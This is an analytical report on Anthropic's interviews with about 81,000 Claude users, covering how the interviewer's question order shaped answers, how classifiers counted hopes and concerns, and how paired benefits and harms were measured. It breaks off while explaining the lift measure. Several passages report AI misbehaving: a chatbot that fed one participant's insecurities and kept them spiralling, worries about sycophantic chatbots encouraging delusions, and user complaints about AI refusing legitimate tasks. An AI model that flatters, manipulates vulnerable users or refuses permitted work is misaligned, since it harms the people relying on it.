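# Hopes and fears about AI in the same people: what Anthropic's interviews with 81,000 Claude users found

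## The study and its claim

In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic invited users of its chatbot, Claude, to talk with an automated interviewer about what they want from AI and what worries them. Over one week, 80,508 people in 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. Anthropic published the results on 18 March 2026 as *What 81,000 people want from AI*. Near the top, the report concludes that hope and alarm about AI exist side by side in the same person, rather than dividing people into optimists and pessimists. This claim can mean at least three things, which require different evidence, so whether the interviews support it depends on which one is meant.

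### Who asked whom

Former employees of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in 2021 after disagreements over AI safety. The San Francisco company's main product is Claude, a family of large language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text and can then hold a conversation, draft documents or write computer code. The public can use Claude through free or paid accounts on Claude.ai. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026 after an offering that raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The company sells AI and also describes advanced AI as a possible threat to human survival, so a finding that ordinary users feel both hope and alarm fits its public position rather well. This is a reason to check how Anthropic reached the finding, but it is not evidence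 that the finding is wrong.

The interviewer was a version of Claude called Anthropic Interviewer. It holds a text interview of 10 to 15 minutes, asking a set list of main questions and improvising follow-ups from the answers. Anthropic (2025) introduced it in a post of 4 December 2025, which also opened the public study and reported a first trial on 1,250 working people, whom the company had recruited through crowdwork platforms (sites where people do small paid tasks).

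A pop-up in Claude.ai invited people to that study, which stayed open for a week. In its March report, Anthropic said it had invited everyone with a Claude.ai account, but the terms it published at launch limited the study to Free, Pro and Max accounts (the free tier and two paid ones) that were at least two weeks old. One participant saw the pop-up in Claude's desktop app on 9 December, saved the conversation and later published all of it in a blog post, *anthropic research subject #80,508*.

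Before people agreed to take part, Anthropic told them that it would use their answers for research and might publish them without identifying details. Anthropic had Claude do much of the reading, using classifiers (prompts that have Claude read a transcript and assign it to categories), and also had Claude pull out representative quotations. A small team of Anthropic researchers analysed the responses, and people checked the chosen quotations by hand for anything that could identify the speaker. The answers concern AI in general, not only Claude, although Anthropic removed the names of other companies' products. Saffron Huang led the project, designed and ran the analysis, and wrote the text; the citation lists 25 authors. They said they did the work because public discussion of AI dwells on abstract risks and benefits, and largely lacks a picture of AI "going well" based on what people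 who already use it want.

Anthropic believes this is the largest and most multilingual qualitative study ever conducted, meaning a study of what people say in their own words rather than which boxes they tick. The largest earlier ones the company found were the USC Shoah Foundation's archive of testimonies and the World Bank's "Voices of the Poor" project, each with around 60,000 participants. The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* accepts the claim as plausible but cautions that those two projects had far greater depth and much higher stakes. That seems right, since the Shoah archive holds accounts of genocide, while Claude users spent a quarter of an hour talking to a chatbot.

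Respondents were also unevenly spread across the 159 countries. By Anthropic's rounded counts, about 23,000 were in North America and 15,000 in Western Europe, together nearly half of the total. East Asia had about 10,000, Sub-Saharan Africa about 2,000, and Central Asia fewer than 1,000. In April 2026 Anthropic published a second report based on the same interviews, *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI*, which covers jobs and productivity.

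### The headline sentence

The March report opens with two groups of quotations, one hopeful and one fearful. In the hopeful group, a freelancer in the United States says Claude helped lead to a correct diagnosis after nine years of wrong ones, and an entrepreneur in Nigeria with no savings thinks smarter use of AI might offer a way out of living hand to mouth. In the fearful group, a technical support specialist in the United States has lost a job because their employer planned to replace them with an AI system, and a software engineer in South Korea observes that humanity has never had to deal with something smarter than itself. Because the quotations come from four different people, a reader who stopped there could easily conclude that people with hopes about AI and people with fears about it form two opposing camps.

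Anthropic wrote that hope and alarm "didn't divide people into camps". For the most part, it found the two in tension within the same person. For example, a lawyer in Israel saves time by using AI to review contracts, but worries that doing so may weaken a skill: "am I losing my ability to read by myself?"

Later, after the figures, Anthropic restates the conclusion more strongly. It wrote that the interviews showed people organised around what they value, such as financial security, learning or human connection, and "managing both hope and fear at once", rather than the separate camps of AI optimists and pessimists that are easy to assume. The Next Web went slightly further, reporting that the duality "was not between optimists and pessimists" but within the same person. *anthropic research subject #80,508*, written by a participant, takes a similar view. It complains that people always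 frame the conversation about AI as "for or against" when actual use is messier: AI helps, it occasionally makes you feel weird, and you use it again the next day.

These statements sound alike, but they do not all make the same claim, and a number that establishes one may be irrelevant to another.

### Three claims in one sentence

The most modest reading is that the typical respondent has both hopes and worries about AI. This report uses "joint mention" to mean that one person states at least one hope and at least one concern, on any subjects. Someone who wants help with a novel and worries about cyberattacks qualifies, and so does the lawyer. Anthropic's finding that only about 11% of people expressed no concern is evidence of this kind.

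The study also makes the more specific claim that people who raise a benefit of AI are more likely than others to raise the harm paired with it. Anthropic picked out five pairs of a benefit and a harm that compete directly, and called each pair a tension, with a "light" side and a "shade" side. One pair sets learning with AI against cognitive atrophy, the loss of skill and of the habit of thinking that may follow from relying on a machine. Another sets emotional support against emotional dependence. Co-occurrence means that one person raises both sides of the same tension. Anthropic's most vivid example is that a person who values emotional support is "three times more likely" to also fear becoming dependent. If this is right, the fear has some connection with the hope, and people aren't just naming unrelated good and bad things.

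The report's first example of a tension within one person is a lawyer, whose quotation does not clearly fit the report's own pairs. The benefit in the quotation is saved time, which Anthropic pairs with illusory productivity, the suspicion that checking the AI's work or meeting higher expectations uses up the hours saved. The lawyer's fear of no longer being able to read belongs with cognitive atrophy, which Anthropic pairs with learning. The lawyer may have spoken of learning elsewhere in the interview, but the quotation alone is a joint mention and would not count as a co-occurrence under those pairs. Still, the time saved and the reading lost clearly come from the same habit.

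The study's boldest claim is that users do not fall into camps. If they did, many would be largely hopeful, many largely fearful, and few in between. The claim is about how attitudes are distributed across all users, so no single interview can confirm or refute it. Anthropic later reported from a survey of Americans that on most questions AI "did not heavily divide" them along the usual partisan, geographic or educational lines. That is a different finding, because it compares groups defined by something other than their views of AI. It does not rule out camps, since optimists and pessimists could be equally common among Republicans and Democrats.

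Joint mention can be universal even when users are divided into two camps. Suppose an interviewer asks 100 users for a hope and then for a worry. Fifty are enthusiasts who talk at length about the software they now write and the businesses they mean to start. When asked for a worry, they say the chatbot sometimes gets a date wrong. The other fifty oppose AI. They expect it to take their jobs and want their governments to stop it, but when asked what they would want from it, they concede that it could fill in their tax return. All 100 have stated both a hope and a concern, so joint mention is 100%.

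The camps could also exist even if people who raise a hope tend to raise the matching fear. Suppose that 20 of the same 100 people are students, ten of them enthusiasts and ten opponents, and that all 20 bring up both learning and cognitive atrophy, while nobody else brings up either. Each subject then comes up in 20% of the interviews. If the two were unrelated, about 4 people would raise both by chance, since 20% of 20% is 4%. Instead 20 do, five times as many, which is a very strong link between the benefit and its harm. But the ten enthusiasts still think the gain is well worth the risk, and the ten opponents still think the reverse. The students raise both subjects because people who study with AI have occasion to think about both of its effects on study.

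The opposite case is also possible. A group of 100 moderates could each have one hope and one fear of equal weight, about subjects picked at random. One might want cheaper medical advice and worry about deepfakes, while another wants more free time and worries about surveillance. The group would have no camps, and people who hoped for a benefit would fear the related harm no more often than by chance.

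| Invented population of 100 users | Everyone states a hope and a concern | Matching benefits and harms go together more often than chance | No camps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts and opponents, each with a token remark on the other side | True | False | False |
| The same two groups, with 20 students who raise both sides of learning | True | True | False |
| Moderates whose hopes and fears fall on random subjects | True | False | True |

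The absence of camps also doesn't guarantee that anyone feels both hope and fear. If all 100 users were delighted with AI and had no worries, there would be no camps, but nobody would feel both.

The evidence for joint mention is a count of interviews that contain both a hope and a concern. How much this count shows depends a good deal on how the concern came up, since an interviewer who asks everyone for a worry will collect more of them than one who waits for people to raise their own. To show co-occurrence, one has to count how many people raised both sides of each tension, only the benefit, only the harm, or neither, and then compare the first number with what chance alone would produce. The comparison is needed because two very common subjects will often turn up in the same interview without any connection between them.

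Finding out whether people divide into camps requires measuring which way each person leans and how strongly, then checking whether those leanings form one cluster or two separate ones. A tally of topics can't show this, because it counts an enthusiast's remark about a wrong date and an opponent's fear of losing a livelihood as one concern each. The sample must also include the people who would make up the pessimists' camp if there is one, which is hard to achieve when everyone in it uses Claude.

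## How the interview asked for a hope and a fear

Anthropic Interviewer asked every respondent for a hope and then for a concern, and it phrased the request for a concern in terms of the hope. Anthropic printed three of the questions in its March report, and three participants have put their whole interviews online, so readers can see both the script and how the interviewer improvised.

### The order of the questions

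In Anthropic's description of the tool, Claude first drafts an interview plan from a statement of the research goals. Researchers edit the plan before the interviews begin. All three published interviews open with the same message. The interviewer introduces itself as an AI and says it will ask about the person's vision for AI, about moments when AI has or hasn't felt helpful, and about "any concerns you have about how AI might develop". People therefore knew from the start that a question about concerns was coming. The interview then runs as follows:

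1. The interviewer asks what the person last used an AI chatbot for.
2. It asks for a wish: if they could wave a magic wand, what would AI help them with?
3. It asks what the wish would make possible, or what larger hope lies behind it.
4. It asks about a time when working with AI felt like a step towards that vision.
5. It asks whether AI might be developed or deployed in ways "contrary to your vision or what you value".
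6. It goes back to an earlier remark and asks for more, while offering to stop there.
7. It sums up, thanks the person, and asks if there is anything else about chatbots, in their life or in society, that Anthropic should understand.

According to Anthropic, many people started out talking about productivity and turned to life outside work only when the interviewer asked what their wish would make possible. A wish to automate emails, for example, became a wish for more time with family. The hope recorded in Anthropic's figures is therefore often one that people mentioned only after the interviewer prompted them.

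Anthropic words its question about progress so far as "Has AI ever taken a step towards that vision for you?", and 81% said yes. In the published interviews, the interviewer instead asked people about a time when AI felt like such a step, which assumes that there was one. It then asked two of the three people what makes AI "particularly good" for this. *SparkMe* (2026), which describes another AI interviewer, defines a leading question as one that adds new content, contains a presupposition or passes judgement on the reply. By that definition, the request for an example is mildly leading, towards the hopeful side.

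The concern question suggests no particular danger, so it does better on this test. But it still links the fear to the hope. Someone who has just spent several minutes describing an ideal AI tutor, and is then asked what would be contrary to that, will naturally think of AI that does the pupil's work. The words "or what you value" leave room for worries about war or surveillance, which some respondents raised. However, in all three published interviews, the interviewer then asked why the danger felt contrary to the person's vision, which linked the fear to the hope again.

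The script also has the interviewer ask everyone for a real example of AI helping, while the question about concerns is about what might happen. Of the three people who published their interviews, only the app developer got a follow-up asking whether the feared thing had already happened. Anthropic found that people spoke from experience more often about benefits than about harms, but some of that gap may reflect what the interviewer asked.

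Anthropic acknowledges part of the problem, writing that asking first for positive visions, and then for concerns that would counter them, may have led people to dwell on tensions and on the positive. Asking for both clearly made people more likely to mention both, but whether it could produce the whole finding depends on the co-occurrence figures. Anthropic left out people who did not answer the concern question. About 1% of respondents named no vision and about 11% expressed no concern, so if both figures describe the same group, at least 88% stated both.

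Because the script asked for both a hope and a fear, it was almost certain that a high share of people would mention both. The 88% figure shows only that few Claude users, when asked directly, say that nothing about AI worries them. Those who said they had no worries tended to see AI as a neutral tool, like electricity, or to trust that people would adapt to any problems.

### Three interviews in full

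The three people who published their interviews are a visual effects artist, an app developer and a hobbyist who makes games. They selected themselves and are probably not typical even of Claude users. All three use AI for programming or other technical work on their computers, and two mention ADHD. The developer notes that the conversation did not stay in their Claude history, so only people who saved a copy could publish one.

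The transcripts look genuine. They appeared on separate sites and their improvised parts differ, but they share a greeting (including a small joke about an AI asking about AI), an identically worded question about concerns, and a closing paragraph.

The artist, who published the transcript as *Interview with Claude* (2025), wished for an assistant that would follow their messages and calendar, order the groceries, and act without waiting for instructions. The interviewer suggested that the deeper goal was to free up mental bandwidth and asked if that was right. The artist agreed and explained how hard life is with ADHD. As an example of AI already helping, they described boarding a flight without having started a render, the slow computation that turns an effects project into finished images. They used their phone on the plane to have Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, find the right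 file and run it, and they delivered the work before landing.

The artist voiced no worry about AI until the interviewer asked for one, then answered at length. Clients now use video generators for the small jobs that used to pay the artist's bills. The artist is struggling for money and plans to leave the trade. In the same answer, the artist added unprompted that they use generative tools too, and have made things that would have been impossible a year earlier.

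Later the interviewer asked how the artist reconciled the hoped-for assistant with these harms: "Do those feel like they can coexist, or does one undermine the other?" The artist answered, "I don't try to reconcile them," then predicted that progress will slow once AI can replace half of all jobs, because going further would not be profitable.

The artist has a strong hope and a strong fear, as in Anthropic's headline, but they concern different capabilities. The hope is for an assistant that keeps a calendar and orders groceries, and the fear is of video generators that take work from visual effects artists. The artist can want one and resent the other without much inner conflict, which may be why they said so little when asked to reconcile the two. The artist's own use of generative tools more closely matches their clients' use of similar ones, and the artist brought up that connection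 without being asked.

The developer, who wrote *anthropic research subject #80,508*, has several side projects and wanted AI to take over the research, organising and planning that keep piling up. When the interviewer asked what this would free them to do, the developer said they wanted to be "the conductor of the symphony" without playing every instrument. They gave the example of adding CarPlay, Apple's system for using phone apps on a car's screen, to one of their apps. They did not understand all the technical details, so they had Claude Code research them and work out a plan before it wrote any code.

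The developer hinted at the fear early, while the interviewer was still asking about the hope, by saying that they wanted AI to be a collaborative part of their work, "not a replacement for it". They explained why when the interviewer asked about concerns. Some tools produce impressive results from almost no input, and if a careful prompt does no better than a lazy one, perhaps the developer's care adds nothing. Near the end, the interviewer returned to this remark and asked what it would mean if being specific stopped mattering. The developer said that someone who is not a "complex thought partner" to the AI is only its "human button pusher".

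In this interview, the hope and the fear are both about AI's ability to turn a rough idea into a finished product. The developer wants AI to do more of that work, but not so much that it no longer matters who had the idea.

The developer's answer to the closing question is the best evidence in the three transcripts that people pair benefits with harms even when nobody asks them to. The interviewer had asked only if there was anything else to add. The developer said that a couple of years earlier, when they were ill and stressed from work, they began talking to a chatbot about it. At first it felt therapeutic, but then the chatbot latched on to their insecurities and encouraged them to keep spiralling, and they spent a few days in a bad state.

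The game maker posted the interview as a text file under the heading *what the ai*. They can program and design games but find the art hard, so they wished for an AI "pair modeler", a play on pair programming, in which two people work on the same code. The AI would help with technical jobs in 3D modelling such as rigging (giving a figure a skeleton so that it can move). Like the developer, the game maker expressed a reservation before the interviewer asked for one. They wanted to speed up the work and their own learning, but not to hand all of it to an AI.

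When the interviewer asked about concerns, the game maker objected to AI that makes art without people. One reason was that the people whose work went into the training data get no compensation. Another was that an artist's struggle to finish a piece matters to them as much as the result. The interviewer summed this up as a fear that AI would replace human creativity instead of multiplying it, and asked if that was right. The game maker replied "basically, yeah" and added another hope, that AI would take over boring work. At the end, the game maker raised a new concern without being asked, that chatbots flatter people and some users do not know when to stop, which might lead to psychosis.

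The game maker's main hope and main fear are also closely related. Both are about AI in creative work, and they differ in whether a person takes part. Anthropic's five tensions probably don't cover this pairing or the developer's, because none of them sets creative help against the loss of human creativity, or help with a project against the loss of control over it. A count based on those five can therefore miss real connections between hopes and fears.

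The interviewer linked some of the hopes and fears itself. It told the developer that they had highlighted a "tension", and before the closing question it thanked all three people for their honesty about both a good experience with AI and their concerns. Anthropic's classifiers categorised whole conversations, so their input may have included these summaries as well as the answers. But the interviewer spent more turns on the hope than on the fear in every case before the closing question. With the artist, it spent seven turns on the hope, two on the fear and two on how they fit together.

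The interviewer may also have known things that participants did not tell it, because it could draw on their earlier conversations if they had switched on Claude's Memory feature, according to an Anthropic help page. In the artist's interview, it mentions their work with n8n, a tool for automating tasks, although the artist never brings it up in the transcript. The interviewer may have learned this through Memory or guessed wrongly.

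### What follow-up questions do to answers

Experiments by other researchers show how an AI's follow-up questions change what people say. They do not show how many people would name a fear without being asked, but they help readers judge the rest of the interview.

In *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (2026), Barari, Angbazo and colleagues randomly assigned 1,800 American adults to three versions of an online survey about the country's most important problem, the economy, news sources and work. One group got no follow-up questions. In the second group, a chatbot told people how it had interpreted their answer and asked if that was correct. In the third, it asked people to say more, or to rephrase an answer it could not understand. The chatbot could ask at most one follow-up per question.

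When people were asked to say more, their opinion answers contained specific details and reasons considerably more often, according to human coders who did not know which group an answer came from. But when Barari and colleagues compared the vocabulary of the answers, they found little sign of new concepts. People mostly seem to have expanded on what they had already said.

*AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) found a somewhat different result with spoken answers. People spoke nearly twice as long to an AI moderator as in an interview with fixed questions, and they covered more themes in three of the four blocks of open questions. If Anthropic's follow-ups had the same effect, they would have raised the number of people who mention both sides of a tension, because people who cover more subjects have more chances to mention both. The kind of follow-up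 matters too. *Chatbots for Data Collection in Surveys* (Jacobsen, Cox and colleagues, 2025) compared four kinds in an experiment with 64 participants and found that different ones worked well at different stages of research.

People also tend to accept a chatbot's account of what they meant. In a study by Barari and colleagues, when a chatbot named a reason for someone's view of the economy, 96% of respondents said it had understood them correctly, but human coders agreed with the chatbot only 67% of the time. For news sources, the figures were 93% and 61%. The researchers attribute this to acquiescence bias, the tendency to say yes to whatever a questioner suggests. This is a reason not to give much weight to the artist's "Yeah" or the game maker's "basically, yeah" when the interviewer asked if its summary sounded right. What each of them added afterwards is better evidence of what they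 meant.

Follow-ups also made some people quit. According to the online appendix to *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*, 43 people (about 7%) dropped out of the group without follow-ups, 64 (about 10%) dropped out of the group that had to confirm the chatbot's interpretation, and 88 (about 13%) dropped out of the group that had to say more or rephrase. Each group had 601 completed interviews. The average interview lasted about 3 minutes without follow-ups and 6 minutes with requests to say more. Anthropic's interviews took 10 to 15 minutes, but people who agree to chat with an AI about AI may be more patient.

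A human interviewer might have got less text from people, but not necessarily worse answers. In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) had 41 university students chat by text with either a small AI model or a trained but non-expert human about times they had needed academic help. The AI asked an average of 31 questions to the human's 14, partly because the researchers' settings allowed so many, and it collected 65% more text. Coders rated the answers about equally specific, at 3.6 out of 5 with the AI and 3.8 with a human, though with so few students the true difference could be as much as about 0.7 points in the humans' favour.

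Both groups of students had a skip button, but only those with an AI interviewer used it. Five of those 20 students skipped questions, 22 times in all, while none of the 21 with a human interviewer did. Guven and colleagues suggest that refusing to answer may feel less awkward with a machine, or that the AI's constant follow-ups had become repetitive. If Claude users felt equally free to skip the concern question, Anthropic's filter would have removed those who did, including any who skipped it because they had no concern. That would make it look more common than it was for people to mention both a hope and a concern.

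## Which hopes and concerns people named

Anthropic recorded one main hope for each respondent but every concern they raised. Most of the hopes were about work, time, money or self-improvement, and the most common concern was that AI gets things wrong. About 88% of respondents probably stated both a hope and a concern, though the figure could be as low as 75%, depending on how Anthropic filtered the answers.

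### Making the categories

According to the study's appendix, quoted in the newsletter essay *Compacting* (2026), Anthropic ran a clustering algorithm, which groups answers by similarity, and derived its categories from the resulting groups. For hopes, Claude had to choose the one thing each person most wanted, but it could choose several categories for concerns because people tended to describe several separate worries.

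The two lists are hard to compare because the figures count only one hope per person but all of that person's fears. Someone who talked about four hopes and four fears is counted as having one hope and four fears, so the figures can't show whether people named more fears than hopes.

The hobbyist game maker, for example, had several hopes, but Claude would have had to choose one category for them, probably creative expression. The game maker's worries about art made without people, unpaid training data and flattering chatbots match three concerns on Anthropic's list.

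### The nine hopes

The largest category of hopes was professional excellence, at 18.8%. These people wanted AI to take over routine tasks so they could concentrate on harder or more meaningful work. One of them, an American healthcare worker, gets 100 to 150 text messages a day from doctors and nurses. Now that AI has made documentation easier, the worker has more patience with nurses and more time to explain things to families. Another 8.7%, in the entrepreneurship category, wanted to start or expand a business with AI doing the work of a team.

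Three of the categories, covering about a third of respondents, are about making daily life easier. Life management (13.5%) means help with schedules, planning and mental burden, and it includes many people who have trouble with focus and organisation. Time freedom (11.1%) means getting time back for family, hobbies or rest. Financial independence (9.7%) means using AI to help earn, invest or otherwise escape money worries.

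Personal transformation, named by 13.7% of respondents, means becoming healthier, happier or wiser with AI as a guide, coach or companion. In this group, 24% wanted a partner to think with, 21% wanted support with their mental health, 8% wanted help with physical health, and 5% wanted a romantic connection with an AI. That 5% is roughly 550 people, or 0.7% of all respondents. Learning and growth is a separate category, named by 8.4% of respondents.

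Societal transformation (9.4%) covers hopes for the world, such as ending poverty or slowing climate change. People in this group talked most often about medicine, followed by education, and many of them had lost relatives or lived with chronic illness. The smallest category was creative expression (5.6%), the wish to make art, games, music, films or books that would otherwise be out of reach.

### The concerns

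Anthropic found that people's fears were more varied and concrete than their hopes. It listed thirteen main concerns, and the percentages add up to far more than 100 because one person could have several.

| Concern | What people feared | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliability | AI makes things up or gets them wrong, and checking its work defeats the purpose | 26.7% |
| Jobs and economy | People lose jobs or pay, and inequality grows | 22.3% |
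| Autonomy and agency | AI makes decisions without oversight, people become passive, or others force them to use it | 21.9% |
| Cognitive atrophy | People rely on AI until they lose skills or stop thinking critically | 16.3% |
| Governance | Laws and democratic oversight fall short, and nobody is clearly liable for harm | 14.7% |
| Misinformation | Deepfakes and propaganda make it hard to agree on what is true | 13.6% |
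| Surveillance and privacy | Governments or companies track people and exploit their data | 13.1% |
| Malicious use | People use AI for hacking, fraud or weapons | 13.0% |
| Meaning and creativity | AI takes over creative work or leaves people without a purpose | 11.7% |
| Overrestriction | Too many safety rules stop AI from doing legitimate things | 11.7% |
| Wellbeing and dependency | People become lonely, use AI compulsively or prefer it to human company | 11.2% |
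| Sycophancy | AI agrees too readily and encourages delusions | 10.8% |
| Existential risk | AI escapes human control or wipes out humanity | 6.7% |

Fewer people raised bias and discrimination (5%), intellectual property and data rights (4%), environmental damage (4%), harm to children and vulnerable groups (3%), harm to democracy (3%) and geopolitics (2%).

Respondents voiced 2.3 concerns on average. This average seems to include people who voiced none, since the percentages for individual concerns add up to almost the same figure. The thirteen main percentages total 194%, or about 1.9 concerns per respondent, and the six smaller ones bring that to about 2.15. Rarer concerns could make up the rest. If the average does include people with no concerns, those who had any voiced about 2.6 each.

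Some concerns on the list are frustrations with AI's limits rather than alarm about AI. People who complain about overrestriction want AI to do more, and one American described the threat as AI becoming "too timid". Concern about unreliability can be fear of disaster, but it can also be annoyance at a product that doesn't work well enough. An employee in Brazil, for example, had to take photos to convince an AI that it was wrong. Someone could easily have both complaints and still want as much AI as possible.

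Anthropic does not report how many people's only concerns were unreliability or overrestriction, but its percentages imply that at most 38.4% of respondents raised either one. Since about 89% raised some concern, at least half of all respondents must have raised one other than these two. The real share is probably much higher, because many people who mentioned unreliability also had other concerns.

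The remaining 11%, or nearly 9,000 people, expressed no concern. Anthropic does not say how many of them saw AI as a neutral tool and how many trusted people to adapt. Some may have had little to say.

### How many people named both

If the 1% who named no hope and the 11% who named no concern are shares of the same group of respondents, then between 88% and 89% named both a hope and a concern. The figure is 88% if those who named no hope and those who named no concern were entirely different people, and 89% if everyone who named no hope also named no concern.

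The percentages for hopes and concerns may not cover the same group of people. The nine hopes add up to 98.9%, so together with the 1% who named none they account for everyone in that analysis. But Anthropic does not say how many people it left out for not answering the concern question, or which figures this affects. *What do you want from AI?* (2026), a newsletter commentary on the study, reports that 97.6% of respondents gave a substantive answer about their hopes and 88.1% about their concerns.

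The 11.9% who gave no substantive answer about concerns may be mostly the same people as the 11% who had none. Claude read whole interviews, so it could have found a concern elsewhere in the conversation for a few people who said little when asked directly. This would explain why the 11% is slightly smaller, and why only 1% had no hope when 2.4% gave no substantive answer about one. If the two groups are mostly the same people, the filter probably applied only to the analysis of the five tensions, where Anthropic mentions it, and the 88% figure is still correct.

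However, a person who says that AI is no more worrying than electricity has given a substantive answer. Anthropic may therefore have first removed the 11.9% who gave no proper answer and then found that 11% of the rest had no concern. If so, only about 78% of all respondents voiced a concern (89% of 88.1%). If Anthropic handled the hope question the same way, about 97% named a hope, and at least 75% named both. This lower figure comes from counting everyone who gave no proper answer as unworried, though some of them surely had concerns.

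*Compacting* reports that Anthropic interviewed 112,846 people and, before counting anything, discarded about 32,000 interviews, more than a quarter, for being "spammy, unserious, or extremely minimal". Very short interviews are less likely to contain both a hope and a concern, so leaving them out almost certainly raised the share that mentioned both. Most of them probably came from people who weren't very interested. But an interview with someone who despises AI and typed only that nobody should build it might also have been discarded as minimal or unserious, and losing such interviews would make a camp of pessimists harder to find.

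### What the categories hide

The list records only one hope per person, so it leaves out most of what people hoped for. Anthropic put 8.4% of respondents under learning and growth, but when it coded the five tensions separately, it found that 33% had mentioned AI's benefits for learning. So at least about a quarter of all respondents saw learning as a benefit but were listed under a different hope.

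Some quotations could also reasonably have gone in a different category, though none of Anthropic's choices is wrong. Anthropic defines societal transformation as hopes for humanity "rather than personal gain", but its example is a software engineer in Poland who hopes AI will help find a cure for their daughter's neural disorder. The example for learning is a parent in Australia who used AI to prepare lessons for their child, so the learner is not the person interviewed. An entrepreneur in Cameroon is quoted under entrepreneurship, but most of the quotation is about reaching a professional level in cybersecurity, design and marketing.

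The hopes in these figures aren't necessarily optimistic, because people answering a question about a magic wand name something they want, whether or not they expect to get it. One person in Germany said that AI should be cleaning windows and emptying the dishwasher so that they could paint and write poetry, and that at present it does the opposite. That answer expresses a wish, but it also criticizes what AI companies have built.

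The wording of the question probably affected which hopes came up. In the interviews, Anthropic asked what AI would do "for you", which invites personal wishes. Personal transformation, which includes emotional support and companionship, came second, and societal transformation came sixth. In its survey of 51,993 Americans, Anthropic instead had people choose their top three hopes from a list of 17. Curing disease came first, with 48%, while therapy and reducing loneliness came near the bottom. It is easier to tick "curing disease" on a list than to think of it when someone asks what you want for yourself. But the question can't explain the whole difference, because the survey covered the American public and the interviews covered Claude users around the world.

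The count of concerns ignores how much each one matters to the person. In its April report, Anthropic quotes a software engineer who is "100% concerned, pretty much 24/7" about losing their job to AI. It also quotes a developer who warns that companies might use AI to replace junior staff. Each worry would count once under jobs and economy. Someone with one fear that keeps them awake would also be counted as having fewer concerns than someone who calmly lists five.

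In Anthropic's own analysis, unreliability was the most common concern, but for many people it was not the main one. Jobs and the economy came second, and that concern was the best predictor of overall sentiment, Claude's rating of how positive or negative a whole interview was about AI. People who worried about jobs tended to be more negative about AI, which suggests that this concern may carry more weight than the others.

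The list also leaves out worries that people have but did not bring up. Only 6.7% raised existential risk, but some of the other 93% may worry about it too. In April, Anthropic made a similar point about its economic figures, which depend on what people "happen to mention", and said that structured surveys should confirm them. In the American survey, people saw a list of 20 possible harms and could flag each one, so they didn't have to think of harms themselves.

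The March report has no table that crosses the nine hopes with the thirteen concerns. Such a table would show, for example, how common worry about cognitive atrophy was among people who most wanted to learn, compared with everyone else. Readers can browse selected quotations by hope and by concern on Anthropic's Quote Wall, but these can't replace counts. A chart in the April report comes closest, comparing how much AI had sped up people's work with how threatened they felt in their jobs. But faster work is a benefit they had already experienced, which may not be what they most hoped for.

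Because each person was counted under only one main hope, even a full table of hopes and concerns would miss some links between benefits and harms. For example, someone who most wanted to do better work but also used AI to learn would appear only under professional excellence. If that person worried about cognitive atrophy, the table would not connect the worry to learning. To find such links, Anthropic had to code the benefits again and allow each person to have several.

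### How accurate the classifiers were

*Compacting* quotes the appendix, which calls the classifiers "hand-validated", meaning that people checked at least some of Claude's work. The March report does not say how many transcripts they checked or how often they agreed with Claude. In April, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its inferences from the interviews, such as people's occupation and career stage, "could be wrong".

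Anthropic described this kind of check in more detail for a June 2025 study of emotional conversations with Claude. It labelled a sample of public chatbot conversations by hand, compared the labels with Claude's, and revised its definitions and prompts until people and Claude agreed more than 80% of the time. That is encouraging about the company's methods, but the result doesn't apply to the interviews because those classifiers sorted different material into different categories.

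The March report allows a rough comparison because Anthropic coded some subjects twice, once in the list of concerns and once in the analysis of tensions. Cognitive atrophy came out at 16.3% in the first and 17% in the second. Unreliability came out at 26.7% and 37%, so the same interviews give two quite different estimates of how many users worry about it. In the analysis of tensions, Anthropic counted anyone who discussed the harm in substance anywhere in the interview, which may have included people who complained about past mistakes but named other fears when asked about their concerns.

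Moderate classification errors would not much change the share of people who mentioned both a hope and a concern. Suppose Claude wrongly attached each of the thirteen main concerns to 2% of the people who had not raised it, and that these mistakes were independent. A person who raised no concerns would then have a 23% chance of being assigned at least one. Since 11% of respondents were recorded as having no concerns, about 14% would really have had none, and the share mentioning both would fall from 88% to about 85%. The same errors would distort the rarer categories far more, and over a quarter of the people counted under existential risk would be there by mistake.

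## How matched hopes and fears were counted

To find out whether particular hopes go with particular fears, Anthropic coded the interviews again for five pairs of a benefit and a competing harm. In all five, the same person raised both sides 1.6 to 3.0 times as often as chance would predict. But in four of the five pairs, most people who mentioned the benefit did not mention the harm.

### The five tensions

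Anthropic used classifiers to look for each side of each tension separately. A side counted if the person discussed it substantively anywhere in the interview, so one person could raise all ten sides.

| Benefit | Share who raised it | Harm | Share who raised it | Share expected to raise both by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | 33% | Cognitive atrophy | 17% | 5.6% |
| Better decisions | 22% | Unreliability | 37% | 8.1% |
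| Emotional support | 16% | Emotional dependence | 12% | 1.9% |
| Saving time | 50% | Illusory productivity | 18% | 9.0% |
| Economic empowerment | 28% | Economic displacement | 18% | 5.0% |

The last column is the product of the two shares in each row, calculated from Anthropic's rounded percentages. Illusory productivity is 18% in Anthropic's chart and 19% in its text, a difference too small to matter here.

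The classifiers also marked whether people were describing something they had experienced or something they expected. Experience included what people saw happen to others, but not what they read in the news. So a teacher who learns a language with AI and sees pupils stop thinking for themselves counts as having experienced both sides of the learning tension, even though the teacher benefits and the pupils are harmed.

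A person can have a strong hope and a strong fear without adding to these counts. The visual effects artist's delivery of a render from a plane would probably count as a firsthand benefit under saving time, and their loss of small jobs to video generators as firsthand displacement. Like the lawyer's gain and fear, these belong to two different tensions. Generative tools also let the artist make things that had been impossible a year earlier. If a classifier labeled that as economic empowerment, the artist might still count under the economic tension.

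Such decisions affect the totals. Unreliability had a higher figure in the analysis of tensions than in the list of concerns, but the economic figure was lower. In the list of concerns, 22.3% worried about jobs and the economy, a category that includes inequality and stagnant wages, while 18% raised displacement in the analysis of tensions. In April, Anthropic reported that one fifth of respondents were concerned about economic displacement.

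### Lift and phi

Anthropic used two measures of how closely the sides of a tension go together. The first, lift, is common in the analysis of shopping baskets, where retailers want to know whether people who buy one product also tend to buy another. Call the benefit A and the harm B, and let P stand for the share of respondents who raised something. Then:

Lift = P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B))

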